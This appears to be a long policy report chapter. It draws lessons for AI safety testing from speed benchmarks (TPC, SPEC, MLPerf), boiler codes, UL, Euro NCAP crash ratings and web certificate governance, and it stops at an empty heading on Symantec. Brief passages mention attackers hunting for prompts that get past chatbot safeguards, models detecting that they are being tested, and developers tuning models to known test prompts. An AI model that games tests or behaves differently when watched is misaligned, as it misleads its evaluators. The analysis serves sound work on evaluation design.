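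Many customers do ask the same questions every week, so the stored answers were not benchmark specials. But the TPC had meant TPC-D to represent unanticipated questions, and it no longer did. It had lost its construct validity, although it still measured time accurately. *TPC Benchmark Status March, 1999* (Shanley, 1999) set out a plan to split TPC-D into one benchmark for predictable questions and one for unpredictable questions, with stored answers banned in the second. The members approved the split by the required two-thirds majority, and TPC-D was obsolete less than four years after its first result. *TPC Benchmark Status May, 1999* (Shanley, 1999) concluded that software can eventually optimise any predefined set of questions, however complex.

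### SPEC and the compiler

SPEC's main benchmark measures how fast a processor runs programs taken from real applications. The latest version includes a chess engine and a Python interpreter. SPEC supplies the programs as source code, and a company that wants a result supplies the computer and the compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor. The compiler is an obvious way to cheat because the programs are compiled before timing starts.

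SPEC's run rules are meant to limit this. Companies may not modify the source code except in narrow circumstances, and they must disclose everything about the system that affects its performance. They must also publish a "base" score, measured with one set of compiler settings for all the programs in a suite. They may add a "peak" score, with settings chosen separately for each program. Customers who don't want to spend weeks tuning their software can look at the base score.

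Each program's score is a ratio, which rises as the program runs faster than it does on a reference machine. For a suite of ten programs, the overall score is the geometric mean:

overall score = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r₁₀)^(1/10).

Combining scores from several programs limits the effect of cheating on any one of them. In April 2023, SPEC (2023) published an overall score of 282 for an xFusion server, with individual scores from 149 to 580. One program, which converts documents from XML, scored 449. If it had scored 300, the overall score would have been about 271, or 4 per cent lower.

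SPEC's biggest recent dispute concerned that program. In early 2024 SPEC added a note to the xFusion result and many others, after ruling that Intel's compiler used prior knowledge of SPEC's code and data to speed up the XML program with a technique of narrow applicability. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) broke the news, and Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* put the number of affected results at over 2,600. "Invalidates" is stronger than SPEC's own wording. SPEC said it would publish no more results that used the technique, but it left the old ones in its database for historical reference and did not call them non-compliant.

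The penalty was mild and came late. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* estimated that the technique had raised Intel's overall results by a single-digit percentage, and noted that Intel had already removed it from the compiler that companies used for its next generation of chips. By then, customers had been buying servers based on the old scores for months. The notes also appeared on results from Dell, HPE and other server makers, although Intel had written the compiler.

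The rules for the 2026 version, which SPEC publishes in full, define a benchmark special in far more detail than the TPC's ban did. An optimisation counts as special if, for example, the name of a SPEC program triggers it. A company can defend an optimisation by showing that it speeds up at least one independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75 per cent, comparing the median of ten runs with and without it. If evidence that an optimisation is special conflicts with evidence of such a speed-up, or neither is available, the committee has to use its judgement.

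SPEC has no independent auditors for this benchmark and assumes in its rules that testers are honest. Companies can publish results on their own or ask for a peer review first. But if a company makes a public claim, any SPEC member may demand the raw files, which the company must produce within ten working days. In SPEC's example, a company advertises a score of 1,000 but turns out to have used 50 chips, and a competitor may then publicly point out that its own machine scores 999 with 25.

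SPEC can demand this because anyone who runs the benchmark has accepted a licence that requires every public result to follow the rules or be clearly labelled as an estimate. The TPC and MLCommons similarly control the use of their names. So these bodies have some power, but it comes from contracts and trademarks and reaches only companies that want to use their tests.

### MLPerf: one submission from start to finish

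A group of companies and universities started MLPerf in 2018 to measure the speed of AI hardware, and MLCommons grew out of it two years later. A chip maker could raise its speed by running a cruder model, because a model that is slightly less accurate can run much faster. This problem had mostly not arisen with databases, since the balance a database returns is either right or wrong.

MLPerf uses reference models and quality targets to keep results comparable. In the closed division, companies use the same data and a model equivalent to the reference implementation, and the output must reach a fixed level of quality. For training benchmarks, *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) extends the equivalence to the model's starting values and training schedule. The open division lets companies change the model, which allows new ideas but makes results harder to compare. Companies must also label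 each system as available, preview, or research, so that customers can tell whether they can buy it.

MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system runs a trained model. The organisers set the rules, submission deadline and review period in advance. To get a closed-division result, a server maker adapts the reference model to its hardware and runs the test. MLPerf's own software, LoadGen, sends the requests to the system, so the company does not control their order or timing.

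According to the MLCommons instructions, the engineers then enter the details of the system, arrange their results in a prescribed folder structure, and run a program that checks for missing or invalid files. They upload all of this for review before anyone outside the process sees the score. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) describes uploading it to a repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

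The reviewers are mostly the company's competitors, because everyone who submits in a round reviews everyone else's submissions. *MLPerf HPC* (2021) describes the process for the scientific-computing version. Automated scripts check the files first, and then submitters check whether one another's code and results follow the rules and make sense. During the review, they can also rerun their own systems with a rival's training settings, which MLPerf calls hyperparameter borrowing. This keeps a company from winning merely because its engineers found better settings, and it gives engineers a good reason to read their competitors' work closely.

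A competitor that files an objection is then supposed to discuss it with the server maker. Under the MLPerf rules, the review is meant to ensure fairness, and submitters should not use it to disqualify competitors over small details. Two-thirds of the submitters can vote to exclude a deceptive submission, or to depart from the rules if, say, the schedule proves unworkable. This gives rivals a great deal of power over one another, which a two-thirds majority could abuse, although its members would all face the same reviewers in the next round.

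An auditor may also examine the submission. Jiang's *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* lists steps for auditors and lets them investigate anything else they find suspicious or interesting. The auditor must document the steps and the company's responses in a report.

Once the result is published, the server maker can advertise it, but MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* let the company use the MLPerf name only to state its score accurately. A company that ran the benchmark without submitting its result for review must disclose that the result is unverified. Only members of MLCommons and its test partners can submit results for review, so verification is one of the benefits the consortium reserves for them.

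A buyer may also ask for the result. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Automotive*, the benchmark is designed for use in requests for information and requests for quotation, in which a carmaker asks suppliers what they can offer and at what price. This stated purpose doesn't prove that carmakers use the benchmark in this way.

### How the tests became the default

Customers wanted these benchmarks because testing every product themselves would have been expensive. In a presentation for the TPC's twentieth anniversary, *The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC)*, Buggert, Nambiar and colleagues (2009) listed savings on in-house testing and comparisons across suppliers among the benefits to customers. Suppliers got an agreed way to compete and to track their own progress. SPEC (2026) describes its processor benchmark as a key tool for server buyers over 37 years. A Polish procurement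 platform hosts a copy of SPEC's *CPU2017 Integer Rate Result* (2021) for a Dell server, printed in November 2022, which suggests that the benchmark has been used in actual purchasing.

Most of this evidence comes from the benchmark bodies themselves, which have an interest in looking indispensable. The TPC, for example, called itself the de facto standards body for transaction processing when it had 40 to 45 members. The three consortia also survived long enough for people to write about them. Another consortium may have had the same rules and failed because its customers did not care.

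Competitors did much of the policing because they had the knowledge and the motive. An Oracle engineer can find a doubtful setting in a Microsoft report much faster than a customer can, and Oracle profits if Microsoft has to withdraw the result. Such policing works only if competitors can inspect the test data, which is why full disclosure mattered so much to the TPC. It also seems to need several competitors of similar strength. SPEC's processor committee includes AMD, Arm, Intel and NVIDIA, and it would be hard for any one of them to get the others to accept special treatment for it.

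Cost probably affected how many results TPC and SPEC each collected. Companies spent hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, on running TPC benchmarks. By January 1998, TPC-C had 143 official results, while TPC-D, which was newer and which Shanley describes as more expensive and complex to run, had only 28. A licence for SPEC's processor benchmark costs a new customer $3,000, and the Intel ruling alone affected more than 2,500 results. The comparison is rough because the periods and the number of products differ, but it suggests that a consortium can get many more results from a cheap test than from a thorough one.

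The bodies also kept changing their tests, although not always quickly. The TPC replaced TPC-D within months of deciding that it no longer measured the right thing. SPEC took nine years after its 2017 suites to release the 2026 ones, for which it considered more than 70 applications and chose 38.

### Does the analogy hold for safety?

The most important difference between speed and safety benchmarks is that companies want to publish their speed. A chip maker with the fastest product will pay to prove it, and one with a slower product can still advertise its price, which is why it mattered that the TPC published cost alongside performance. Companies gain less from publishing safety results and risk more. If a developer's chatbot explained how to make a poisonous gas in 30 of 1,000 attempts, the developer would get bad press, and perhaps a lawsuit, even if every competitor's chatbot did worse.

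SPEC can demand a company's raw files only once the company makes a public claim about its results. A company that runs the test and dislikes its score can therefore disclose nothing. This does little harm when most companies want to publish their scores, but in safety testing the companies that don't publish may be the ones that matter most, and customers don't always treat a missing score as a bad sign.

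Measuring safety also differs from measuring speed. Two people with accurate clocks will agree on how long a program took, but they may disagree on whether a chatbot's answer about mixing cleaning products was a helpful warning or instructions for making toxic gas. Speed benchmarks still require judgement about what to time, just as safety benchmarks require judgement about what counts as harm. TPC-D timed its queries accurately but ended up measuring how well companies had prepared for 17 known questions. However, a customer who distrusts a speed benchmark can time its own software, while a customer who distrusts a safety score may learn nothing until something goes wrong.

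Chatbots also face attackers, who search for prompts that get past their safeguards. Nobody tries to slow down a customer's chip by searching for the one program that it runs badly, so an average score is less useful to a buyer as a measure of safety than as a measure of speed. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 1,000. An ordinary user may never see one. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and a skilled attacker will do better by learning from the failures. The adversaries of performance benchmarks have been the companies taking the test, and a safety test would have to cope with both those companies and outside attackers.

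People who think the lessons still carry over can accept most of this. Shanley divided the TPC's work into making good benchmarks and making a good process for reviewing them, and compared the two to law and order. Designing a benchmark depends heavily on whether it measures speed or harm, but much of the review process does not. An advertiser can misquote a safety score as easily as a speed score. A developer can also tune a product to known prompts, and the remedy, letting rivals inspect the details before publication, is the same whatever the score measures. MLCommons has acted on something like this view by running its safety benchmark, AILuminate, alongside MLPerf.

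The reply is persuasive for some rules and weaker for others:

| Rule for speed | Possible rule for safety | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Publish full details of the tested system | Publish the model version, filters, settings and test harness | Publishing the prompts lets developers train on them, and some replies are dangerous in themselves |
| Ban optimisations that help only on the benchmark | Require an improvement to show up on independently written prompts | A compiler technique can be switched off for comparison, while training usually changes the whole model |
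| Let rivals challenge a result | Let rivals rerun the test on the product | The developer can change an online product before the rerun |
| Retire a test when companies have optimised for it | Replace prompts on a fixed schedule | Scores from different years may no longer be comparable |

SPEC's 1.75 per cent rule is probably the most useful idea to borrow. A safety consortium could ask somebody else to write new prompts on the same subject and check whether the chatbot was about as safe on those. It wouldn't have to prove that the developer had trained on the original prompts. This would catch a chatbot that had memorised the test, but it wouldn't show whether the developer had intended that.

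No review process can give a company a reason to submit a product that it expects to fail. None of the three bodies had to provide such a reason, because a company could still sell a computer with a slow result. The most promising precedent may be the request for quotation. A carmaker can use one to ask every bidder for an MLPerf result, including bidders with slow products who might not volunteer theirs. A hospital buying a chatbot could ask every supplier for a safety result in the same way, and a supplier with a bad result could then withhold it only by giving up the sale.

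## Case histories of boiler codes, electrical safety marks and crash tests

Testing boilers, electrical goods and cars is closer to AI safety testing than measuring computer speed is, because a bad result means the product may kill somebody. In each industry, a body without legal power of its own wrote safety rules or tests that became routine. The pressure on manufacturers came from state law for boilers, from fire insurers for electrical goods, and from customers and bad publicity for cars.

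### Boilers

More than 2,000 steam boilers exploded in the United States during the 1880s, but the explosion that changed the law happened in March 1905 at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. An old backup boiler shot up through three floors and the roof, killing 58 people and injuring 117, according to *140 Years and Counting*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) recounts that a manager at the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler saw no sign of carelessness and blamed a defect that was "impossible to discover". If he was right, more inspections would not have prevented the disaster, and the remedy was to set rules for how to build boilers.

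Massachusetts wrote such rules through a five-man Board of Boiler Rules. One ASME account says the state set up the board, while another, *The True Harnessing of Steam*, says the society did. The first version of the rules was about three pages long, limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch, and gave guidelines for plugs and rivets. Manufacturers objected to "needless government interference", but in 1907 the state passed a law on operating and inspecting boilers.

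The private code came afterwards. In 1911 Edward Meier, president of both ASME and a boiler company, proposed that the society write one. The committee's chairman, John Stevens, had served on the Massachusetts board. ASME says it relied on volunteers from manufacturers, boiler users, government agencies and other interested groups, so their employers presumably bore much of the cost. The 1914 edition, published in 1915, had 114 small pages. The code has since grown to 28 books, according to ASME.

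States and Canadian provinces made the code binding by writing it into their boiler laws, and a national board of inspectors followed soon after the first edition. Companies that sold boilers in several states had good reason to want one code, since the alternative was a different set of rules in each state. Their situation resembles the compatibility game, but only because Massachusetts had already removed the option of having no rules.

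ASME reports that many countries use the code and that it has contributed significantly to public safety. The safety claim is plausible, but ASME publishes the code and so is not a neutral source. Better steel and the decline of steam power would also have reduced explosions.

### Electrical goods

Electric lighting brought a new cause of fire into buildings, and fire insurers paid for much of the damage. William Merrill, a young electrical engineer who had worked as an inspector for Boston's fire insurers, checked the installations at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago. Many were new and unproven, but the fair ran without a major electrical fire, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. Merrill then opened a small laboratory with $350 of equipment and signed his first test report in March 1894. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), named after the insurers, or underwriters,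 who backed it.

Merrill's engineers tested products for years before publishing a standard. Their first, for tin-clad fire doors, appeared in 1903, according to UL Research Institutes' *129 Years*. By 1900, other bodies had already produced more than five nationally recognised electrical safety standards in the United States, and PASS National describes the result as a nightmare for manufacturers, electricians, insurers and consumers. AI developers and their customers may face a similar problem.

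Insurers funded UL at first, and they lost money if it approved a product that started fires. UL later relied on fees from manufacturers who wanted certification, according to SuperMoney's *Underwriters Laboratories*, an article on a consumer-finance website. A manufacturer who pays for a test wants to pass it, so the later arrangement carries the risk of lenient certification that Lerner and Tirole analysed. UL's reputation and outside supervision provide protection against this risk.

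Insurers also made the tests matter, because they could charge more for a building full of untested equipment or refuse to cover it. They knew what fires cost, and at its 1922 annual meeting their association, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, was dismayed by the country's fire losses, which came despite years of work on public awareness (UL, 2019). Government became involved much later. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US agency for workplace safety, now keeps a list of Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories whose approval it accepts. UL is one of several on the list, so a manufacturer can choose any laboratory that the agency has found competent.

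UL has written more than 1,700 standards, and SuperMoney reports that its marks appear on 22 billion products a year. That reach is impressive for a laboratory that began with $350, but it is weak evidence of global acceptance in the strict sense, because a kettle can carry a UL mark in a country whose regulator ignores the mark. It is even weaker evidence of fewer fires, since insurers were alarmed about losses in 1922, 28 years after the laboratory opened. Losses might have been worse without UL, but we can't tell from a national total.

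### Car crash tests

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) published its first ratings in February 1997, when European law was just starting to require frontal and side crash tests. The results of the legal tests stayed secret, so customers could not tell a car that barely passed from one that did much better. The US government had published crash ratings since 1979, and Euro NCAP brought the idea to Europe. It awarded stars for protecting the people inside the car and rated pedestrian protection separately.

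Carmakers had no vote on the tests. Around 2020 Euro NCAP had 12 members: six national governments, the government of Catalonia, three motoring organisations, a consumer federation, and a British research centre that works for motor insurers. Euro NCAP describes itself as neither a government agency nor part of the car industry. Full members sit on the committee that steers the programme. Testing is expensive because one assessment involves four full-scale crashes and many smaller tests, according to Euro NCAP's *The year in numbers* (2020). Carmakers eventually began sponsoring tests of their own models, but the members still decided what counted as a good result.

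Publicity made the ratings effective. Of the seven small cars in the first batch, the Ford Fiesta did best with three stars out of four, while the Rover 100 got one and was off the market within months, according to *20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017) by The AA, a British motoring organisation. Manufacturers attacked the programme, saying that cars would have to be built like battering rams to pass and that four stars were impossible, The AA adds. Five months after the first results, the Volvo S40 became the only one of 13 family cars to earn four stars (Euro NCAP, 1997), which disproved the manufacturers' claim that the rating was impossible.

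The next claim was that small cars could not be expected to earn five stars. Renault's Laguna, a family car, earned five in 2001, and its much smaller Modus did so in 2004. According to What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests*, Renault had understood before its competitors that it needed better head protection in side impacts and seat belts that did less damage to the chest. The European Commission says that manufacturers were initially "very hostile", but that Renault and others later advertised their stars. At the programme's tenth anniversary, Fiat's chief executive said that European carmakers were proud to be associated with it.

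The same manufacturers were much slower to protect pedestrians. The European Commission called their response very poor. Only one car had earned four stars for pedestrian protection, and fewer than 7 per cent had earned three. Manufacturers resisted partly because the early pedestrian tests gave inconsistent results. But engineering changes were also expensive, could spoil the look of a car, and mostly protected people other than the buyer. Progress came after 2009, when Euro NCAP introduced a single overall rating that required a minimum pedestrian score for a good result. An AI consortium could likewise refuse a good overall grade to a chatbot that protects its users but helps them to defraud strangers.

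Euro NCAP has repeatedly made its stars harder to earn. It added automatic emergency braking to the rating in 2014, then tests of whether the brakes respond to pedestrians (2016) and cyclists (2018). Still, 75 per cent of the 55 cars it tested in 2019 got five stars, according to Trafikverket, the Swedish Transport Administration, so buyers who looked only at the stars could see little difference between most cars. The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026* calls the 2026 revision the biggest change in more than a decade. A car now needs continuous tracking of the driver's eyes and head to get five stars, according to *Euro NCAP*, from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC). Because of these revisions, a five-star rating from 2026 means something very different from one awarded in 2001.

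### Do more stars mean fewer injuries?

Researchers have checked Euro NCAP's ratings against real accidents, which hardly anyone has been able to do for an AI safety benchmark. The obvious method, counting injuries per car, would be misleading because some models attract reckless drivers. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks*, avoided much of this problem by studying collisions between two cars. Both drivers are in the same crash, so the other car serves as the comparison. For each star level they calculated

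relative risk = (x₁ + x₂) / (x₁ + x₃),

where x₁ is the number of crashes that injured both drivers, x₂ the number that injured only the driver of the rated car, and x₃ the number that injured only the other driver. With four-star cars, 20 crashes severely injured or killed both drivers, 11 only the driver of the four-star car, and 28 only the other driver. The relative risk is therefore 31/48, or 0.65.

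Weight complicates the comparison, because the heavier car in a collision changes speed less. Lie and Tingvall estimated that each 100 kilograms changed the risk by 7 per cent, and they adjusted their results for weight. Their data came from Swedish police reports between January 1994 and March 2000.

| Rating | Crashes with a severe or fatal injury | Relative risk | Relative risk after removing the effect of weight |
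|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,227 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Two stars | 226 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Three stars | 267 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Four stars | 59 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Lie and Tingvall's main finding is that cars with three or four stars were about 30 per cent safer than cars with two stars or none, which matches the unadjusted column. After the full adjustment, the risk in four-star cars was 21 per cent lower than in two-star cars, so part of the raw difference was due to weight. Three-star cars were on average 190 kilograms heavier than two-star cars. There was no clear difference in minor injuries between star ratings.

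The four-star result rests on only 59 crashes, and Lie and Tingvall write that the study should not be seen as proof that the ratings have predictive value, especially for individual models. A company that takes safety seriously will probably build good cars and also do well in the tests, while a car designed entirely for the tests might do badly on the road.

Later Swedish studies had more data and found similar differences. A 2010 study of police and insurance records found that the risk of serious or fatal injury was 23 ± 8 per cent lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars. The risk of death was 68 ± 32 per cent lower, but that estimate is too imprecise to show much about the size of the effect. By 2019, Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues had data on 202,360 two-car crashes for *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP*. They found that the risk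 of serious or fatal injury was 22 ± 4 per cent lower in five-star cars, and the risk of death 40 ± 16 per cent lower.

*Real-world performance of vehicle crash test* (Segul-Gomez, Lopez-Valdes and Frampton, 2010), a British study, examined 1,259 cases from 1996 to 2008 in which the crash closely resembled one of the tests. By contrast with the Swedish results, it found no statistically significant relationship between the scores and death or severe injury. In frontal crashes, drivers of cars with one of the poorer ratings for head protection had 0.6 times the odds of a severe head injury compared with drivers of the best-rated cars, the opposite of what the ratings imply. But the margin of error ran from 0.2 to 1.7, so the poorer-rated cars could have been much safer or much more dangerous. The study is a good reason to doubt the cut-off points for particular parts of the body, but it is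 not strong enough to overturn the Swedish results on the overall stars.

The pedestrian ratings also seem to reflect real differences in safety. In German accident records from 2009 to 2011, a pedestrian's chance of dying was 0.58 per cent when the car had a pedestrian score of 5 points and 0.37 per cent when it had 22.

### Weaker cars in other markets

A Euro NCAP rating applies only to the car as sold in Europe. Press material for Green NCAP, Euro NCAP's sister programme on emissions, warns that a model sold elsewhere under the same name may have different equipment. When Latin NCAP began testing in 2010, many models did badly in the frontal crash test, although their manufacturers routinely earned five stars in Europe. Some of these models were ostensibly the same as cars sold in Europe under the same names.

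The best-known case involves the Tsuru, which Nissan sold in Mexico. Its design dated from 1992, Autocar notes. Latin NCAP had given it no stars by 2013, but Nissan kept selling it. In October 2016, testers crashed a Tsuru into a Nissan Versa from the US market. Both cars were made in Mexico. *Crash test*, from the US insurers' road-safety institute, IIHS, reports that the Tsuru had no airbags and its structure collapsed, so its driver would very likely have had life-threatening injuries. The Versa performed well. On the eve of the test, Nissan announced that it would end Tsuru production the following May, according to Global NCAP's *Nissan Finally Take Zero Star Tsuru Out Of Production Following NCAP Campaign*.

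Latin NCAP's *The Nissan Tsuru has been involved in over 4000 deaths* counts deaths between 2007 and 2012. The figure doesn't show how many of those people would have survived in a better car. A bad rating can go a long time without effect. The Tsuru lasted more than three years after its zero-star rating, compared with a few months for the Rover 100 after its one star. David Ward, the head of Global NCAP, blamed Mexico's lack of minimum crash rules in a statement carried by RoadSafe's *Zero Star Tsuru taken out of production*. Latin NCAP accused the car industry of blocking and delaying such rules. Poorer customers may also have had few safer cars to choose from, in which case more information would not have helped them much.

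The law differs between regions too. The United Nations publishes vehicle regulations, but each country decides whether to apply them, and the United States has its own federal standards. Ratings programmes usually start from the local legal test and make it harder, so they inherit these differences. In the American side-impact rating, a barrier angled at 27 degrees hits the car at about 62 kilometres an hour. Programmes in Europe, Australia and Asia have used a perpendicular impact at 50 to 55 kilometres an hour. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, became compulsory in Europe, the United States and Australia, while Latin NCAP could only make it a condition for five stars.

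Crash ratings have therefore spread around the world without becoming a single baseline. Japan, South Korea, China, Australia, Latin America and South-East Asia all have their own programmes, which borrow heavily from one another. The equivalent for AI would be a dozen similar national tests, and a chatbot with stricter filters in London than in Lima. Varying safety by market would be easier for an AI developer, who can change a setting, than it was for Nissan, which needed a different car.

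### Physics, accident records and insurers

Crash testers can rely on steel bending the same way in a laboratory as on a road, but a language model's answer can change with the wording of a question, and the model may detect that it is being tested. This difference has narrowed because much of a modern car's safety depends on software. From 2026, Euro NCAP checks speed-limit displays on real roads as well as test tracks, because the displays depend on maps and cameras that may be wrong.

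Researchers can still validate the software in cars, because they can count accidents. One study found 38 per cent fewer rear-end crashes with low-speed automatic braking. If two groups of cars are on the road equally often and one is truly 30 per cent safer, researchers need about 250 serious accidents in total to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Sweden's police could supply records of that many. Nobody has a comparable record for AI, and police seldom record which chatbot a fraudster used. This kind of validation is impossible for a catastrophe that has never happened, such as an AI-assisted pandemic.

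Euro NCAP's crash testers also did not need manufacturers' permission. They could rate a car even if its maker opposed the programme, so a company could not hide bad results by staying silent. Outsiders can test a public chatbot in the same way, as the HELM Safety group did, but they usually can't see the safeguards behind it, and they can't test a model that a company uses only internally.

Insurers were useful in all three industries because they had figures on losses and a financial reason to reduce them. The Swedish insurer Folksam has published its own car ratings based on real injuries since the mid-1980s, so it can tell when a laboratory test is misleading. Companies that insure AI have far fewer claims to learn from, and they would have to pick a test before they knew whether it predicted losses. The fire insurers of 1894 were in a similar position with electricity, which was new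 and little understood. They paid for a laboratory anyway, and it tested products for nine years before it published its first standard.

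## Case histories of industries that set rules for their own members

Fire insurers could punish the makers of bad electrical goods because the insurers were outside the electrical business. An industry that writes rules for its own members also needs someone to punish violators, and the members may be reluctant to do it because the violators are their own suppliers, customers and competitors. The five industries in this section differ in who enforces their rules, and one has almost no enforcement.

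| Industry | Who writes the rules | Who can punish a breach | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web certificates | CA/Browser Forum | Browser makers | Browsers reject the company's certificates |
| Card payments | A council set up by five card networks | The networks, through banks | The business can no longer take cards |
| Nuclear power | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Other operators, an insurer and a federal regulator | The regulator shuts the plant |
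| US brokers | FINRA | FINRA, under federal supervision | Expulsion, which ends business with the public |
| Gene synthesis | International Gene Synthesis Consortium | Hardly anyone | Loss of membership |

Failed voluntary bodies leave fewer records than successful ones, as with the benchmark consortia, so these cases can show how enforcement works but not how often a voluntary body finds an enforcer.

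### Web certificates

When somebody opens their bank's website, the browser checks that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site presents a certificate, a small file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, or issuer, has vouched for that tie. Every browser has a list of trusted issuers, and if the certificate leads back to one of them, the page loads normally. Otherwise the user gets a warning.

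Any issuer on the list can vouch for any website. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, put the number of trusted issuers at about 600 in 2011. An attacker who breaks into the least secure of them can impersonate any site, including one that bought its certificate from the most secure. ENISA concluded that websites have little incentive to choose a more secure issuer. The buyer premium for careful issuing is therefore close to zero, but a careful issuer still pays for checks that a careless one skips, as in the costly-safety game.

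Certificate issuers and browser makers formed the CA/Browser Forum in 2006. Its *Bylaws* describe it as a voluntary gathering that has no legal status as an association and "no regulatory or industry powers over its members or others". The forum's rules still became the minimum for issuers worldwide, which makes it the closest precedent for what AI safety consortia are trying to do.

### DigiNotar's audits

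In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, including some for government services. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues reconstructed the attack for the Dutch interior ministry in *Black Tulip* (2012). The intruder entered the network on 17 June, reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July, and created the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, cancelled the false certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the problem. It did not immediately tell its customers or the government.

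On 28 August somebody publicly posted a false certificate for google.com that DigiNotar had missed. An attacker had been using it for weeks to intercept traffic to Google. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. They also identified 531 false certificates, but the intruder had tampered with the logs, so nobody could be sure the list was complete. That made DigiNotar's genuine certificates suspect too. Browser makers removed the company from their lists of trusted issuers, and it went bankrupt.

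An independent auditor had checked DigiNotar every year against a European standard, yet ENISA noted that the company had weak administrator passwords, inadequate logs and no antivirus protection. The audit report on DigiNotar's website certified that its "management system" for issuing certificates met the standard, but such a system can comply while the servers are insecure. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that an AI developer follows its own safety framework and still miss a dangerous model.

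DigiNotar was also small enough to remove. In March 2011 the same kind of attack had hit Comodo, which had about a quarter of the world market. ENISA thought issuers of this size could be called too large to fail, because removing one would have disrupted websites around the world.

### How a voluntary document became compulsory

The Forum adopted its Baseline Requirements in November 2011, less than three months after the DigiNotar attack became public. The attack may have added urgency, but it did not start the work. CA/Browser Forum (2011) described a multi-year effort by more than 50 organisations. The rules cover how issuers verify a customer's identity, how strong the cryptographic keys have to be, how to cancel a bad certificate, and much else. They became binding in stages:

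1. The members voted. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 62* (2011) set 1 July 2012 as the effective date and recorded that members expected all issuers to comply, whether or not they belonged to the Forum.
2. The Forum admitted that this expectation had no force. According to the opening page of the CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted Certificates* (2011), the rules are not mandatory "unless and until" software suppliers adopt and enforce them.
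3. The Forum asked the makers of browsers and operating systems to do that, by making the rules a condition for a place on their lists.
4. It also asked the two main audit schemes, WebTrust and ETSI, to write criteria for checking compliance. The new ETSI criteria took effect in November 2012 and the WebTrust ones in January 2013, so for the first few months the rules applied but the audits did not cover them.
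5. Microsoft and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, already required yearly audits by a third party. Once the audits covered the new rules, an issuer that ignored them risked its place on the list.

Issuers of more than 94 per cent of valid public certificates had promised to comply before any of this machinery was working. They had helped to write the rules, which Delignat-Lavaud, Abadi and colleagues (2014) describe in *Web PKI* as a compromise between security and existing business practices. For example, issuers could keep selling certificates for names on local networks until October 2016, although such certificates authenticate nothing.

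### Did issuers follow the rules?

Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues examined about 1.5 million certificates from around the time the rules took effect, with data up to July 2013. They found significant but uneven adoption. The share of certificates with an identifiable policy statement had risen tenfold, while the number issued for local network names had hardly changed. This is roughly what the joining condition predicts, because adding a line of text costs an issuer nothing, whereas refusing to sell a product loses customers.

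*Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*, a later study by Kumar, Wang and colleagues, covers a longer period. They turned the Baseline Requirements and an older internet standard into 220 automatic checks and ran them on 240 million certificates.

| Year of issue | Certificates | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2.3 million | 12.4% |
| 2013 | 2.9 million | 8.4% |
| 2014 | 3.6 million | 2.9% |
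| 2015 | 7.0 million | 0.5% |
| 2016 | 50 million | 0.04% |
| 2017 | 102 million | 0.02% |

Part of this fall in the error rate comes from new, fully automated issuers. Let's Encrypt, the largest, had issued 37 million of the certificates valid in July 2017, and 13 of them contained errors. But the number of faulty certificates also fell, from about 287,000 in 2012 to 23,000 in 2017, and most of that drop came before the boom in 2016. So either the older issuers also improved or their customers moved to better ones.

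Small issuers improved much less. In 2017, 48 per cent of issuing organisations made errors in at least a tenth of their certificates, and eighteen made errors in all of them. For issuers of more than 100,000 certificates, Kumar and colleagues found a moderate to strong correlation between errors and removal by browsers. For small issuers, there was no relationship between errors and how much people discussed the issuer on Mozilla's public mailing list, where much of the policing takes place.

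The automatic checks also can't detect whether the issuer verified that its customer really controlled the website, which is the purpose of the system. A false certificate for google.com could pass all 220. A safety consortium would have the same problem if it measured compliance by whether developers had filled in a report correctly.

### Two houses and a veto

Under the current bylaws, a ballot needs the support of at least two-thirds of the issuers that vote and half plus one of the browser makers that vote. In November 2011 the Forum had 40 issuers and seven software suppliers, so the issuers could have outvoted the suppliers in a single pool. With separate counts, neither group can pass a rule without the other. An AI consortium could count the votes of developers and their large customers separately too, without needing equal numbers of each.

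But the equality exists only inside the Forum. In 2019 issuers voted down a proposal to cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate to about a year. Apple then announced that its products would reject longer-lasting certificates issued from September 2020 onwards, and issuers had to comply. In 2025 the Forum voted for a much larger cut, which lowers the maximum to 47 days in March 2029, according to *Root Causes 486*, a podcast by the issuer Sectigo. Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* reports that 25 issuers and all four browser makers voted in favour, five issuers abstained and none voted against. The result may overstate issuers' support, because they had learned that voting no might achieve nothing.

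This also fits Farrell and Simcoe's point that a deadlocked committee moves faster when a large customer can bypass it. But browser makers aren't neutral. Google and Apple can use the Forum when it agrees with them and ignore it otherwise.

### Removing Symantec

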